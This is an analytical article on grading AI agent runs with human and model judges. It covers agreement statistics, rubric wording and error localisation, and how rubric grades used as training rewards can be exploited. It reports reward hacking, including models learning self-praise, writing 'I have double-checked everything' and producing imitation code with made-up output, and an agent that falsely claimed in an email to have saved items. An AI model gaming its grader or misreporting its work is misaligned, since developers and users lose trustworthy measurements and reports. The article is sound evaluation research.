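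The 128 runs also came from a single agent. On 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash, the judge's kappa with a human grader was 0.49, and on 32 by GPT-5.4 Mini it was 0.60. Jang and colleagues attribute the lower values partly to the small samples and partly to the lack of the grader calibration they had used for the original set. A small sample makes kappa less certain but doesn't tend to lower it. If the lack of calibration explains the fall, the judge's apparent quality depends on how well the human graders have prepared. The judge may also be worse at grading these agents, which would matter more because benchmarks are used to compare agents. Developers should therefore check a judge on runs from every agent it will rank.

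### The same evidence for people and the judge

In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) had three people grade each run. In a typical task from this Apple benchmark, a user played by a language model sends photos of products and asks the agent to add some of them to a shopping cart. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, receives the conversation, the images, all tool calls with their results, and a list of changes to the database. It gives a pass or fail on each of five criteria, and a run has to pass all five.

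The three people, all experts on tool-using agents, graded 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They had the same instructions as the judge and the same evidence, including the database changes. On average, pairs of experts agreed on 89.3% of runs, with a kappa of 0.78. The judge agreed with the majority of the three on 86%, with a kappa of 0.71.

This comparison is fair because the human graders and the judge had the same evidence. One agent in the benchmark sent an email claiming that it had saved some products, although the cart and the wish list were empty. A person who saw only the messages might have passed that run, while a judge with access to the database would have failed it. They would have disagreed because they saw different evidence, so their disagreement would not have measured how well the judge applies the rubric.

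But if everyone lacks the same evidence, their verdicts can agree and all be wrong. The experts and the judge relied on the same description of a successful result. If that description contains a wrong part number, they will all fail an agent that reads the right number from the picture. The designers tried to remove faulty tasks beforehand. Of the 300 that reached the final human review, they corrected about 50 and discarded 42. Nobody could ask the users what they had wanted, because the users were language models following a script. The auditors of the IRS's reviewers had a similar problem in 2006, when their only evidence was the reviewers' own notes. A developer could check for this problem by having a few people do the task themselves before grading the agent, then counting how many of their verdicts differ from those of graders with the usual evidence.

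### What the agreement figures leave open

The judge could score above the experts' kappa of 0.78, which Ma and colleagues call a ceiling, because they compared the judge with a majority of three people, and a majority is steadier than one person.

The published figures allow a fairer comparison, at least within limits. Three people who each give a pass or fail are either unanimous or split two to one. In a split, only one of the three possible pairs agrees. If $u$ is the share of unanimous runs, then

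$$u + \frac{1-u}{3} = 0.893$$

so the experts were unanimous on 84 of the 100 runs and split on 16. The judge differed from the majority on 14 runs. If all 14 were among the split ones, the judge agreed with an individual expert 90% of the time on average, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. If none were, the figure is 81%, which is clearly worse. The experts' individual verdicts would show where in this range the judge falls.

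The experts also gave only one verdict on the agent's work per run, so the study did not test the judge's five separate verdicts. One of the benchmark's main findings depends on those five. Ma and colleagues report that 53% of failures by the best agent, Claude 4.5 Opus, were factual errors, mostly from misread images. They count a failure as a factual error if the judge passes the run on task completion but fails it on information accuracy. The judge could confuse the criteria because they overlap, and then the 53% could be wrong even if the pass rate is right. For example, a message to the wrong person fails both "instruction following" and "no side effects", since the instructions mention recipients under both.

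A separate judge checked whether the simulated user had behaved properly, and it did much worse. One expert found 10 runs with a faulty user. The judge caught four of these and raised 17 false alarms. Removing the runs it flagged hardly changed the ranking of agents, but since the judge missed six of the ten faulty users, undetected ones may still have affected the results.

### Similar agreement, different pass rates

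Ma and colleagues tested four models as judges on the same 100 runs. The experts' majority had passed 44 and failed 56.

| Judge | Kappa with the majority | Passed, of the 56 that people failed | Failed, of the 44 that people passed | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 2 | 12 | 34 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 0.74 | 10 | 3 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.68 | 9 | 7 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 2 | 18 | 28 |

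Sonnet and Qwen agreed with human graders about equally often, but Sonnet was strict and Qwen was lenient. The researchers chose Sonnet because it rarely passes a bad run, and they advise readers to treat the success rates based on its grades as lower bounds.

This choice affects the benchmark's headline, that even the best agent completes fewer than half of the tasks. Claude 4.5 Opus passed 48.8% under Sonnet, 53.5% under Gemini and 58.5% under Qwen. A rough correction for Sonnet's errors gives an even higher figure. If $p$ is the share of runs that people would pass, Sonnet's pass rate should be

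$$p \times \frac{32}{44} + (1 - p) \times \frac{2}{56}$$

For this to equal 0.488, $p$ has to be about 0.65. The estimate assumes that Sonnet makes errors at the same rates on Opus's runs as on the whole sample. Only 20 runs in the sample were Opus's, so the true figure could be well below or above 65%. The ranking of agents is much more reliable, since it was nearly the same with Sonnet, Gemini and Qwen as graders (rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99).

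Correcting for a judge's overall severity would not remove its favouritism toward its own company's agents. On average, the Qwen judge scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher than the Gemini judge did, and other agents 1.3 points higher. Anyone who ranks a company's agents with that company's judge should also have another company's judge score the same runs.

### Full credit for partial success

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2, and its rubric describes the behaviour that earns each score. Suppose an agent manages repairs in a block of flats, and one criterion is whether it warns the tenants before it shuts off the water. It might earn 2 for warning all of them, 1 for warning only some, and 0 for warning nobody.

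Three psychologists scored 100 runs without knowing which model had produced them or how the judge had scored them. Their instructions were to use only observable behaviour, not guess at the agent's intentions, record where they found the evidence, and give the lower score if two were defensible. The judge's scores matched the human scores exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 items. The average difference was 0.09 points, which implies that nearly all the disagreements were by a single point. In the most common disagreement, the human score was 1 and the judge's was 2.

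The instructions may explain part of this. The judge's prompt had no rule about giving the lower score when in doubt. It also let the judge use the agent's reasoning as evidence, though only as the weakest kind. In MM-ToolSandBox, by contrast, people and the judge worked from the same instructions. Dong and colleagues could add the missing rule to the prompt and have the judge rescore the disputed items before concluding that the model scores generously whatever its instructions.

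Over-crediting helps agents that leave things half done. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, each worth two points if fully met and one if partly met. One agent fully meets six and ignores four, so it earns 12 of 20 points, or 60%. Another partly meets all ten and earns 10 points, or 50%. If the judge gives full credit for three of the ten partial results, the second agent rises to 65% and overtakes the first. Agent-ValueBench mainly compares two values within a run, so generosity towards both partly cancels out, but this doesn't happen in a benchmark that ranks agents by their total scores.

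It is also unclear whether a fourth psychologist would do better or worse than 91.8%, because Dong and colleagues don't report how often two psychologists gave an item the same score. They do report a reliability of 0.86 for the three psychologists' average score on each value, which implies about 0.67 for a single psychologist. When the judge graded the same runs five times, its scores agreed on 94.8% of items, so random variation in the judge may account for some of its disagreements with people.

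### How the three rubrics word their criteria

| | iOSWorld | MM-ToolSandBox | Agent-ValueBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Specific to each task | The same five for every task, plus a description of success for each task | Specific to each task |
| Scores | Met or not met | Pass or fail | 0, 1 or 2, with a description of each |
| Main rule for doubtful cases | A pass needs clear evidence | Tool results and database changes outweigh the agent's claims | People give the lower score; the judge has no such rule |

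General criteria save work and give every run the same headings, but graders have to decide what "instruction following" means in each case. MM-ToolSandBox leaves them less to decide by adding small rules. For example, the judge accepts reasonable paraphrases and numbers within 1% of the right value, and ignores a made-up email address if the app requires one to save a contact. Like the IRS's $5 limit for calculation errors, these rules settle disputes that would otherwise recur.

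Specific criteria leave less to the grader's judgment but take more work, and they can be wrong in ways that general ones can't. The iOSWorld rubrics contain 1,123 criteria. A coding agent generated the tasks, and people then tried each one on the simulator. Of the 175 candidate tasks, 44 needed corrections, in some cases because a criterion referred to a screen that the agent could not reach. For Agent-ValueBench, psychologists reviewed all 4,335 rubrics, repaired 327 and rewrote 46.

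A middle score gives developers more information than pass or fail, but graders can then disagree about two boundaries instead of one. The judge and the psychologists disagreed most often about the boundary between partial and full success, which a pass/fail rubric also has to draw somewhere. The description of a score of 2 (full success) therefore needs the most care. For example, "every tenant receives the warning at least an hour before the shut-off" is better than "warns the tenants properly", which leaves graders to decide what "properly" means.

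### Rewriting a vague criterion

One task in iOSWorld's *Trajectories*, a page of sample runs, asks the agent to find a job posting for a technical program manager. The agent has to create a file called "Interview Prep" with "a brief summary of the job" and two questions for a recruiter. Suppose that the rubric said "The agent writes a good, brief summary." One grader might want the salary, another might object to the length, and a third might pass anything that reads well. These criteria would leave less room for disagreement:

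1. The file "Interview Prep" contains a summary of no more than 100 words.
2. The summary gives the job title and the employer's name as they appear in the posting.
3. It mentions at least two requirements and one benefit from the posting.
4. It makes no claim about the job that the posting does not support.

Two graders who have the file and the posting should rarely disagree about the first three criteria. The fourth still needs some judgment, but a grader can defend a fail by quoting the unsupported claim.

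The new criteria no longer measure whether the agent chose the right facts. Suppose the posting asks for five years' experience, a move to Dublin, fluent English and a laptop, and offers free lunches. A summary that mentions fluent English, the laptop and the lunches meets all four criteria. One that mentions the experience and the move but no benefit fails the third, although it would help the user more. The 100-word limit is also arbitrary, and an excellent summary of 104 words would fail.

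The rubric could name the facts that have to appear, such as the move to Dublin, so that its author decides once what matters instead of leaving it to every grader. This works in iOSWorld, where the posting is the same in every run, but not in live work, where nobody has read the posting before the agent finds it. For live work, a developer could keep the four criteria and add a separate question, such as whether the summary would prepare the user for the interview. Several people should answer it, and their average should not count towards the pass/fail result, because they will probably disagree more about this question than about the four criteria.

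## AI agent runs graded on scales and searched for errors

Some qualities of a run vary by degree, such as how sensibly the agent orders its steps and how useful its final answer is, so benchmark designers often have graders score them from 1 to 5. Other designers ask graders to mark every error in the run.

### Scores from 1 to 5

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that answer financial questions using data tools. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored six qualities of each run from 1 to 5. To check the judge, six people in three pairs scored three of those qualities, on 30 runs each. Partners scored independently, and each pair saw runs from only one agent, without knowing which.

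| Quality | Two people (Krippendorff's alpha) | Judge and the people's average (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the tool calls | 0.709 | 0.631 |
| Logical order of the steps | 0.979 | 0.857 |
| Quality of the final answer | 0.567 | 0.720 |

Graders agreed least on the final answer. Its rubric combines accuracy, completeness, clarity and presentation into one score, and graders weighted them differently. An answer that gives the right revenue figure but ignores half of the question could reasonably get a 2 or a 4. Scoring these qualities separately would help, as would a rule such as "an answer that omits part of the question gets at most 3". Some graders were also harsher than their partners, which added to the disagreement. In two of the three pairs, the partners' average scores for final answers differed by 0.8 points.

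The alpha of 0.979 for logical order is suspiciously high. In each of the three pairs, the two graders' averages over ten runs differed by 0.2. If graders gave only whole numbers, partners' scores must have differed by at least six points in total across the 30 runs, and alpha with squared differences could not exceed 0.975. One published average suggests that some graders used half points, which would make 0.979 possible, but only if scores varied unusually widely between runs.

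Cao and colleagues report that every grader put the three agents in the same order. But no grader scored more than one agent, so differences between the agents' scores could also come from differences between the pairs of graders. For final answers, one grader gave GPT-5.4 an average of 2.4, while another gave the supposedly weaker Qwen3.5 an average of 2.9. If each pair had scored some runs from all three agents, a pair's severity would have affected the agents equally.

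Model judges also differ in how they use the scale. When Cao and colleagues replaced Claude with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, the ranking of 13 agents hardly changed (rank correlation 0.989), but the top agent's average for factual correctness fell from 2.65 to 1.93. They therefore advise readers to compare agents under one judge and not to treat the scores as absolute.

### Why a judge can match an average so well

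On the final answer, the judge's agreement figure of 0.720 is higher than the people's 0.567. The paper's text calls both weighted kappa at one point, but its tables show that 0.567 is Krippendorff's alpha. The two statistics are similar enough to compare if the researchers used the version of alpha that squares differences. The more important difference is that 0.720 measures the judge's agreement with the average of two people, while 0.567 measures agreement between two individuals.

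Suppose one person scores an answer 4, another scores it 2, and the judge scores it 3. The judge matches the people's average, but the right score might be 4 because the second person overlooked a correct figure in a footnote. In that case, the judge and the average are both one point too low.

Averaging alone raises agreement by an amount that we can estimate. Suppose that each person's score is the answer's real quality plus an independent error, that all errors have the same variance, and that two people's agreement is $r$. If real quality has a variance of 1, each person's error variance is $e = (1-r)/r$, and the error variance of the average of two is $e/2$. A third person who is no better than the first two would then agree with their average at

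$$\frac{2}{(1+e)+(1+e/2)} = \frac{4r}{3+r}$$

For the final answer this gives 0.64, so averaging explains about half of the gap between 0.567 and 0.720. With only 30 runs, the judge's figure has a standard error of about 0.09, so chance could explain the rest. On the other two qualities the judge did worse than expected of a third person, with 0.63 instead of 0.76 for relevance and 0.86 instead of 0.98 for logical order.

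Even a judge that clearly beat the formula would only be better at predicting people's average scores. A fairer comparison of the judge with people needs at least three human graders. With three, each person's scores can be compared with the average of the other two, and the judge's scores can be compared with those same averages.

*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) scored travel-planning agents from 1 to 5. In multi-turn conversations, the judge's scores differed from people's by 0.52 points on average, and people's scores differed from each other's by 0.48. Two graders who chose at random between 4 and 5 would also differ by 0.5 on average, so these figures mean little without the spread of the scores.

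### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when a grader's overall impression affects the scores on separate qualities. For example, a grader impressed that an agent found the right invoice quickly may also credit it with checking the total, although the transcript shows no check.

*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge to score each turn (one round of reasoning and action) of an agent's run on four qualities: whether the agent pursues the right goal, works efficiently, uses the information it has, and verifies its results. The prompt tries to keep one score from influencing the others by telling the judge to score each quality independently and warning that all four rarely deserve the same score.

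Three people scored 50 turns, two from each of 25 tasks, after practising on five others. They too were told to score each quality independently. Their kappa with each other was 0.874. The judge's kappa with their average was 0.851 overall and ranged from 0.829 for verification to 0.872 for pursuing the right goal. The judge again had the advantage of being compared with an average.

A halo effect can exist even when people and the judge agree closely, because both may form the same overall impression of a run. Across 13,641 runs, the judge's scores on different qualities had correlations of 0.49 to 0.67. Some of this correlation probably reflects a real link between the qualities, since an agent that pursues the right goal also wastes fewer steps. A developer could test for the halo effect by deleting a verification step from some transcripts and giving the original and edited versions to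 different graders. If the score for pursuing the right goal also falls, the halo effect is the likely cause.

The warning in the prompt could itself distort scores by leading the judge to give different scores to a turn that deserves full marks on all four qualities. Asking for separate evidence for each score avoids that problem. Another option is to score each quality with its own prompt, as Cao and colleagues did, although the judge then has to read the transcript once per quality.

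### From single turns to whole runs

ClawTrack scores a whole run by averaging the scores of its turns. Wu and colleagues did not check these run scores against scores given by people, and a grader that agrees with people on single turns may still disagree with them on whole runs.

Averaging over turns removes independent errors but not a grader's steady liking or dislike of a run. It also removes much of the real variation, since most runs contain both good and bad turns. Suppose that the real quality of turns has a variance of 0.0625, of which 0.0100 comes from differences between runs. A grader's error has a variance of 0.0100, of which 0.0060 is a steady reaction to the run. The reliability of a single turn's score is then 0.0625/0.0725 = 0.86. For the average of 25 turns it is

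$$\frac{0.0100 + 0.0525/25}{0.0100 + 0.0525/25 + 0.0060 + 0.0040/25} = 0.66$$

If the grader's errors were all independent from turn to turn, the reliability for whole runs would be 0.97. A test on two turns per task cannot show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

The people in this test saw the transcript only up to the turn they were scoring. A search that looks pointless at turn 5 may supply a fact the agent needs at turn 20, and a grader of the whole run would give credit for it. An average can also hide one terrible turn. If 30 turns score 0.9 and the 31st scores 0 because the agent sends a customer's data to the wrong person, the run still averages 0.87. ClawTrack avoids this with a separate outcome score, which drops to zero after a serious safety violation.

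### Marking every error

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) published 148 agent runs with 841 marked errors. The agents researched questions on the web or repaired software. Four people with software engineering experience read each run in order. For every error, they recorded the exact operation in the log, the category, supporting evidence, a description and the impact. They also scored each run as a whole from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including reliability and security.

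Marking took about 30 minutes for a research run and 40 for a repair, and four rounds of checking brought the total to roughly two hours per run. The raw logs averaged 287,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) for research and 617,000 for repairs, and the longest had 7.5 million. Because the logs repeat earlier messages many times, people had less new text to read than these totals. On average, a research run had 8 logged operations and a repair had 33.

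Deshpande and colleagues report high agreement because reviewers changed only 5.3% of operations in a sample of research runs and 5.6% in a sample of repairs. But the reviewers were checking existing marks, and it is easier to be lenient when checking marks than when marking a run from scratch. Most operations also contain no error. At the dataset's average rate, about 330 of the 1,141 operations reviewed would contain one, and reviewers changed about 62, or roughly one change for every five faulty operations.

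Even after all this checking, another team that reviewed the research runs found real errors that the original graders had missed.

### Six specialised judges

In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (GPA stands for goal, plan, action), Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced a single judge with six, each looking for one kind of problem: inconsistent logic, inefficiency, departures from the plan, a poor plan, the wrong choice of tool, or faulty use of a tool. They tested the judges on 59 TRAIL research runs containing 281 marked errors.

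| | Found | Found and located |
|---|---|---|
| Six specialised judges | 267 (95%) | 241 (86%) |
| One judge, told how the agent is built | 154 (55%) | 138 (49%) |
| One judge, not told | 151 (54%) | 87 (31%) |

A judge counted as locating an error only if it cited the right operation in the log. The researchers credit the improvement to dividing the work among six judges, which is plausible, but those judges also had one or two examples from human-graded runs and six chances to mention each error. A stricter test would run the single judge six times with the same examples and pool its findings.

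More chances also mean more false alarms. 88% of the errors located by the judge of tool use matched an error that people had marked, compared with only 35% for the judge of plans. Some of the unmatched reports were real errors that people had not marked, so the true false-alarm rates are lower than these figures imply. Measuring how much lower would require checking a sample of the unmatched reports.

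Deciding whether a judge has "found" an error also requires judgment. People accepted that the tool-use judge had found 96.9% of the errors in its area, while an automated checker looking at results from the same prompts accepted 78.6%.

This study is less clear about how well humans agreed. According to an appendix, three people graded all 117 research runs on the six qualities, from 0 to 3, with an agreement rate of 0.70 on the runs used for development and 0.67 on the test runs. The appendix doesn't specify whether this is percent agreement or a statistic that allows for chance. According to the main text, however, one person scored the runs and another verified the scores. If the second person saw the first one's scores, their judgments were not independent.

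The judges' figures show why the choice of agreement statistic matters. On efficiency, the judge's scores matched the human scores on 36% of test runs after the researchers merged the two middle scores, yet the paper reports a kappa of 0.76. Ordinary kappa can't exceed percent agreement, so the 0.76 must come from a weighted kappa or from scores that were grouped or collected differently.

### Agreeing on the failure but not the step

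Graders who agree that a run failed may still disagree about where it went wrong. In an invented run, a user asks for a company's 2025 revenue in euros:

1. The agent misspells the company's name in a search, but the search engine finds the company anyway.
2. It opens the 2024 annual report, although the 2025 report is next to it in the list.
3. It copies the revenue from a page headed "2024".
4. It converts the amount correctly.
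5. It presents the result as the 2025 revenue without checking the year.

| Instruction to the grader | Step |
|---|---|
| Mark the first mistake | 1 |
| Mark the first mistake that made the answer wrong | 2 |
| Mark the last step at which the agent could have prevented the wrong answer | 5 |

All three answers are right under their own instruction, so a rubric has to specify which instruction applies. Under TRAIL's prompt, judges must mark the first instance of an error, except for excessive tool calls, where they must mark the last.

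Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, looked for the decisive error in 184 failed runs by teams of agents, a collection they call Who&When. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and if several qualify, the earliest counts:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{the run fails, but succeeds if step } t \text{ is corrected}\}$$

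In this thought experiment, correcting a step also makes the later actions correct. Read literally, that makes the misspelling in step 1 decisive, because correcting it would also correct step 2. But the researchers also say that graders had to pick the most severe mistakes, which suggests that step 2 is decisive.

Three experts spent a total of 84 hours on the 184 runs. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own answers and settled their remaining disagreements about these through discussion. The published answers are the ones they agreed on together, so they don't show how often two experts would independently choose the same step. If the agent's environment can be restored, a developer can replace part of this guesswork by correcting one step, letting the agent continue from there ten times, and counting the successes.

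Graders can also notice different errors. Suppose that a run contains three errors and that each of two graders notices any one of them with a probability of 0.7, independently. Each grader finds at least one error 97% of the time, so if any error means a fail, their verdicts match on about 95% of such runs. But the chance that their lists of errors are identical is only

$$(0.7^2 + 0.3^2)^3 = 0.20$$

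### How length affects grading

Longer transcripts give graders more evidence to miss and more steps to choose from. In TRAIL, models were worse at locating errors in longer logs (a rank correlation of −0.51 between length and accuracy). In the Who&When runs by one team of agents, GPT-4o's accuracy in naming the exact step of the error fell towards zero for runs of 93 to 130 steps. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

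These results measure models' accuracy, not agreement between people, who can skim repeated text and go back to a suspicious step. They also do not isolate the effect of length. A run may be long because the task was hard or the agent got lost, and either could make its errors harder to judge. Lucky guesses also become rarer as the number of steps grows. In Who&When, random guessing picked the right step in 19% of runs with at most ten steps, but in only 4% of longer runs.

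Developers could measure how run length affects agreement among their own graders by having two people independently score runs of similar difficulty in several length bands. For a cleaner test, they could put the same error into a short run and a copy with twenty harmless steps added, then give the two versions to different graders. If graders agree less on the longer version, length is the likely cause.

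### Segments, evidence and assisted search

Splitting a run into segments lets a grader concentrate on less text at a time. Zhang and colleagues compared ways of doing this on the longer runs, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| How the judge read the run | Right agent | Exact step | Within five steps | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once | 57% | 4.4% | 43% | 17,000 |
| Repeated halving | 44% | 6.9% | 36% | 35,000 |
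| One step at a time | 36% | 7.9% | 34% | 88,000 |
| Whole run first, then the chosen agent's steps | 57% | 12.3% | not given | 149,000 |

Reading the whole run was best for finding the responsible agent and the rough location of the error. Reading step by step was slightly better for finding the exact step, but its lead was only about two runs out of about 58. The combined method did best and cost nearly nine times as much as reading the run once.

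The judge that read one step at a time stopped at the first mistake it saw, so a harmless slip could end the search. A judge that repeatedly halves the transcript loses the decisive step for good if it picks the wrong half once. Both methods also struggle with errors that are visible only when two distant steps are compared, such as when the user sets a limit at step 2 and the agent exceeds it at step 40. Human graders who work in segments could reduce this problem by reading the task and the final result first, then keeping a short list of the user's requirements beside them.

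Marking evidence, as the graders in TRAIL did, makes each reported error quick to check. It also shows how two graders disagree. If they cite the same operation but choose different categories, the category definitions need revising. If only one of them cites it, the other may have overlooked it. But marking evidence can't show how many errors both graders missed, because neither will have marked them.

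In assisted search, a model suggests where to look and a person decides. The six judges of Jia and colleagues could suggest where to look, as could a tool that shortens the transcript. *TraceSIR* (2026) describes a tool that condenses long runs into a standard format before other models look for problems and their causes. The tool's quality depends on the underlying model, and a grader who reads only the condensed version will miss any detail the model dropped.

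Assisted search may also inflate agreement between graders. Jia and colleagues' judges missed 14 of the 281 errors and detected another 26 without locating them. If two graders check only the judges' suggestions, both will miss the same 14 errors and count as agreeing on them. A developer could have some graders read a random sample of runs without the suggestions, then count the errors that only they find.

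## Grades used to train AI agents

When developers use scores to compare agents, a grading error misleads them about an agent but doesn't change its behaviour. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so the agent can learn behaviour that the judge wrongly scored highly.

### From rubric scores to changed behaviour

In an earlier form of this training, which Christiano and colleagues described in 2017, people chose the better of two attempts and a model learned to predict their choices. With a rubric and a model judge, one round of training goes like this:

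1. The agent attempts the same task several times, often 8 or 16.
2. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met for every attempt.
3. A program combines the verdicts into one number per attempt, the reward.
4. The program compares each reward with the others for the same task.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that what it wrote in above-average attempts becomes more likely, and what it wrote in below-average ones less likely.
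6. The updated agent attempts new tasks.

If $g_{ik}$ is 1 when attempt $i$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, a common version of steps 3 and 4 is

$$R_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_{ik}}{\sum_k w_k} \qquad A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

where $\bar{R}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for that task. Four attempts with rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 get values of $A$ of 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Only the first becomes more likely.

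If a judge added 0.1 to every attempt's grade, the four values would stay the same, so uniform leniency does no harm here. Leniency causes trouble when it raises some attempts' grades more than others. *CogEvol* (2026) trains models to generate learning pages, and its reward averaged 0.54 on pages that people scored 0.25 on average, but that gap alone doesn't show that training went wrong.

### Crediting individual steps

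When each attempt gets a single reward, its good and bad steps get the same credit. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often steps get the wrong credit in 1,000 maths solutions written by a small model. In solutions with a correct answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with an incorrect answer, 49.9% were right.

Their method makes the judge name the step to which each criterion applies. The criteria describe necessary steps, known mistakes and optional insights. A program adds up the rubric credit $d_{ik}$ for step $k$ of attempt $i$, compares it with the same step in the other attempts, and adds the result to the ordinary credit for the outcome $r_i$:

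$$A_{ik} = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r} + \frac{d_{ik} - \bar{d}_k}{s_k}$$

Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose to 72.5%, compared with 69.0% when the model got one rubric score per solution. The model went round in circles in 26.5% of its solutions, compared with 48.1% when it got the single score. The untrained model did so even more often, in 56.8% of solutions, but it hardly ever wrote self-correcting phrases. The model trained with a single score wrote 25 of them on average, probably because the rubric rewarded visible checking.

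To test the judge, two of the paper's authors graded 664 rubric items from 100 solutions. They agreed with the judge on 89.3% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.76. When both the judge and the authors named a step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time. If disagreements about verdicts and steps are independent, they matched on both for about 72% of such items. Graders from outside the project would have provided a stronger test, because the authors knew what the method needed to show.

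When the judge graded ten solutions ten times each, its verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time, so chance variation explains little of its 10.7% disagreement with the authors. Most of its errors would recur if it graded the same solutions again, and a model can learn from recurring errors.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on maths and code, where the model numbers its own steps. Agent runs would be harder because step 3 may be a database search in one run and an email in another. A developer would have to match steps by purpose before comparing them.

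### Rubrics written by a model

*ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) trains agents that use tools and websites. A language model reads the task description and writes five weighted criteria, each with a description of every score from 1 to 5. For a hotel booking, the criteria include whether the agent filtered by date, location and price, and whether it captured the confirmation. The judge then scores each step on each criterion and states how relevant the step is to that criterion, so a run of eight steps takes 40 separate judgments.

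A program combines the step scores into one score per criterion, giving later steps more weight, and discards runs that fall below a minimum on any criterion. It then pairs better runs with worse ones, and training makes the better run in each pair more likely relative to the other. The published formula for combining steps multiplies each score by its relevance but doesn't divide by the total relevance, so irrelevant steps count as zeros. If two of eight equally weighted steps concern a criterion and both earn a 5, the criterion scores 1.25 and falls below the default minimum of 2.5. If the software follows the formula, it penalises agents for steps that had nothing to do with the criterion.

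The paper reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, above the 0.80 that Ding recommends before deployment. This alpha compares three repeated gradings by the same judge, so it measures the judge's consistency, not agreement between different graders. A more informative result is the judge's correlation of 0.79 with experts' scores on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. In 32% of the 50 large disagreements that Ding inspected, the judge had given too much credit for partly finished long tasks. The iOSWorld judge that read one step at a time had the same weakness.

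Even so, the training raised the agent's success rate on WebArena from 12.3% to 27.8%, compared with 21.0% when an older judge with fixed criteria chose the pairs. An agent can learn useful behaviour from an imperfect judge, provided that the judge's errors don't give the agent an easier way to earn the reward.

### When wrong passes become a habit

Suppose that a judge passes every good run and 10% of bad ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 runs.

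| | 20% of runs are good | 5% of runs are good |
|---|---|---|
| Good runs that earn the reward | 200 | 50 |
| Bad runs that earn the reward | 80 | 95 |
| Share of rewarded runs that are bad | 29% | 66% |

The same judge looks much worse on hard tasks, because there are more bad runs for it to pass by mistake. If these mistakes are random, they mostly just slow learning down. A good run always earns the reward and a bad run earns it a tenth of the time, so training still favours good behaviour on average.

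Now suppose the wrong passes have a cause. The judge passes any run whose final message says "I have double-checked everything", and 10% of runs happen to say it. On the hard tasks, this sentence gets the same reward as solving the problem, appears in twice as many runs as a correct solution, and is far easier to produce. Once the agent writes it every time, the judge passes everything. Its rate of wrong passes has risen from 10% to 100%, although the judge hasn't changed. Every attempt now gets the same reward, so the agent can learn nothing more from it. A test before training would have found a 10% error rate in both cases.

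Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted random and systematic errors in a program that checked arithmetic answers. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the checker instead passed any answer that contained a particular word, the outcome depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi's (2026) review of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, reports that 85.6% of answers were right after training with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". The model could write "Certainly" before a sound calculation, but it worked in "python" by writing imitation code and making up the output.

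Marking correct answers as wrong did less damage. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. Random errors can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a model whose performance collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped.

### Experiments with lenient rubric judges

Training can teach a model to produce work that passes the judge even if the model doesn't recognise the judge, because training reinforces whatever passes. Representatives on the IRS help line, by contrast, had to recognise a test caller before they could tailor their answers to the test.

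Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, using grades from either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 training steps, they checked the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to pass. They counted a pass as wrong only if three leading models all rejected it. This strict test probably misses some errors.

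| Training judge | Wrong new passes, medicine | Wrong new passes, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge had wrongly passed only about 10% of all medical criteria. At the first check, its errors were already concentrated among the criteria it newly passed, and they became more so with training. The model trained with this judge peaked at step 200 on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The judge's own scores kept rising, so they didn't show the decline.

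About a third of the errors, the largest group, came from criteria that required two things when the answer supplied only one. Designers can reduce these errors by splitting such criteria in two.

A better judge does not fix a bad rubric. When the three leading models judged with the rubric, they preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong medical judge on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to including something, and only about 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Judges without a rubric have their own biases, and a preference for short answers may explain some of the gap, but the fall in accuracy is harder to attribute to bias.

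The weak judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* had naturally occurring faults. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known faults, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The model exploited the planted fault in six of eight tests, starting between training steps 68 and 478. It found a fault sooner if the rewarded habit already tended to appear in good answers. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted fault, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

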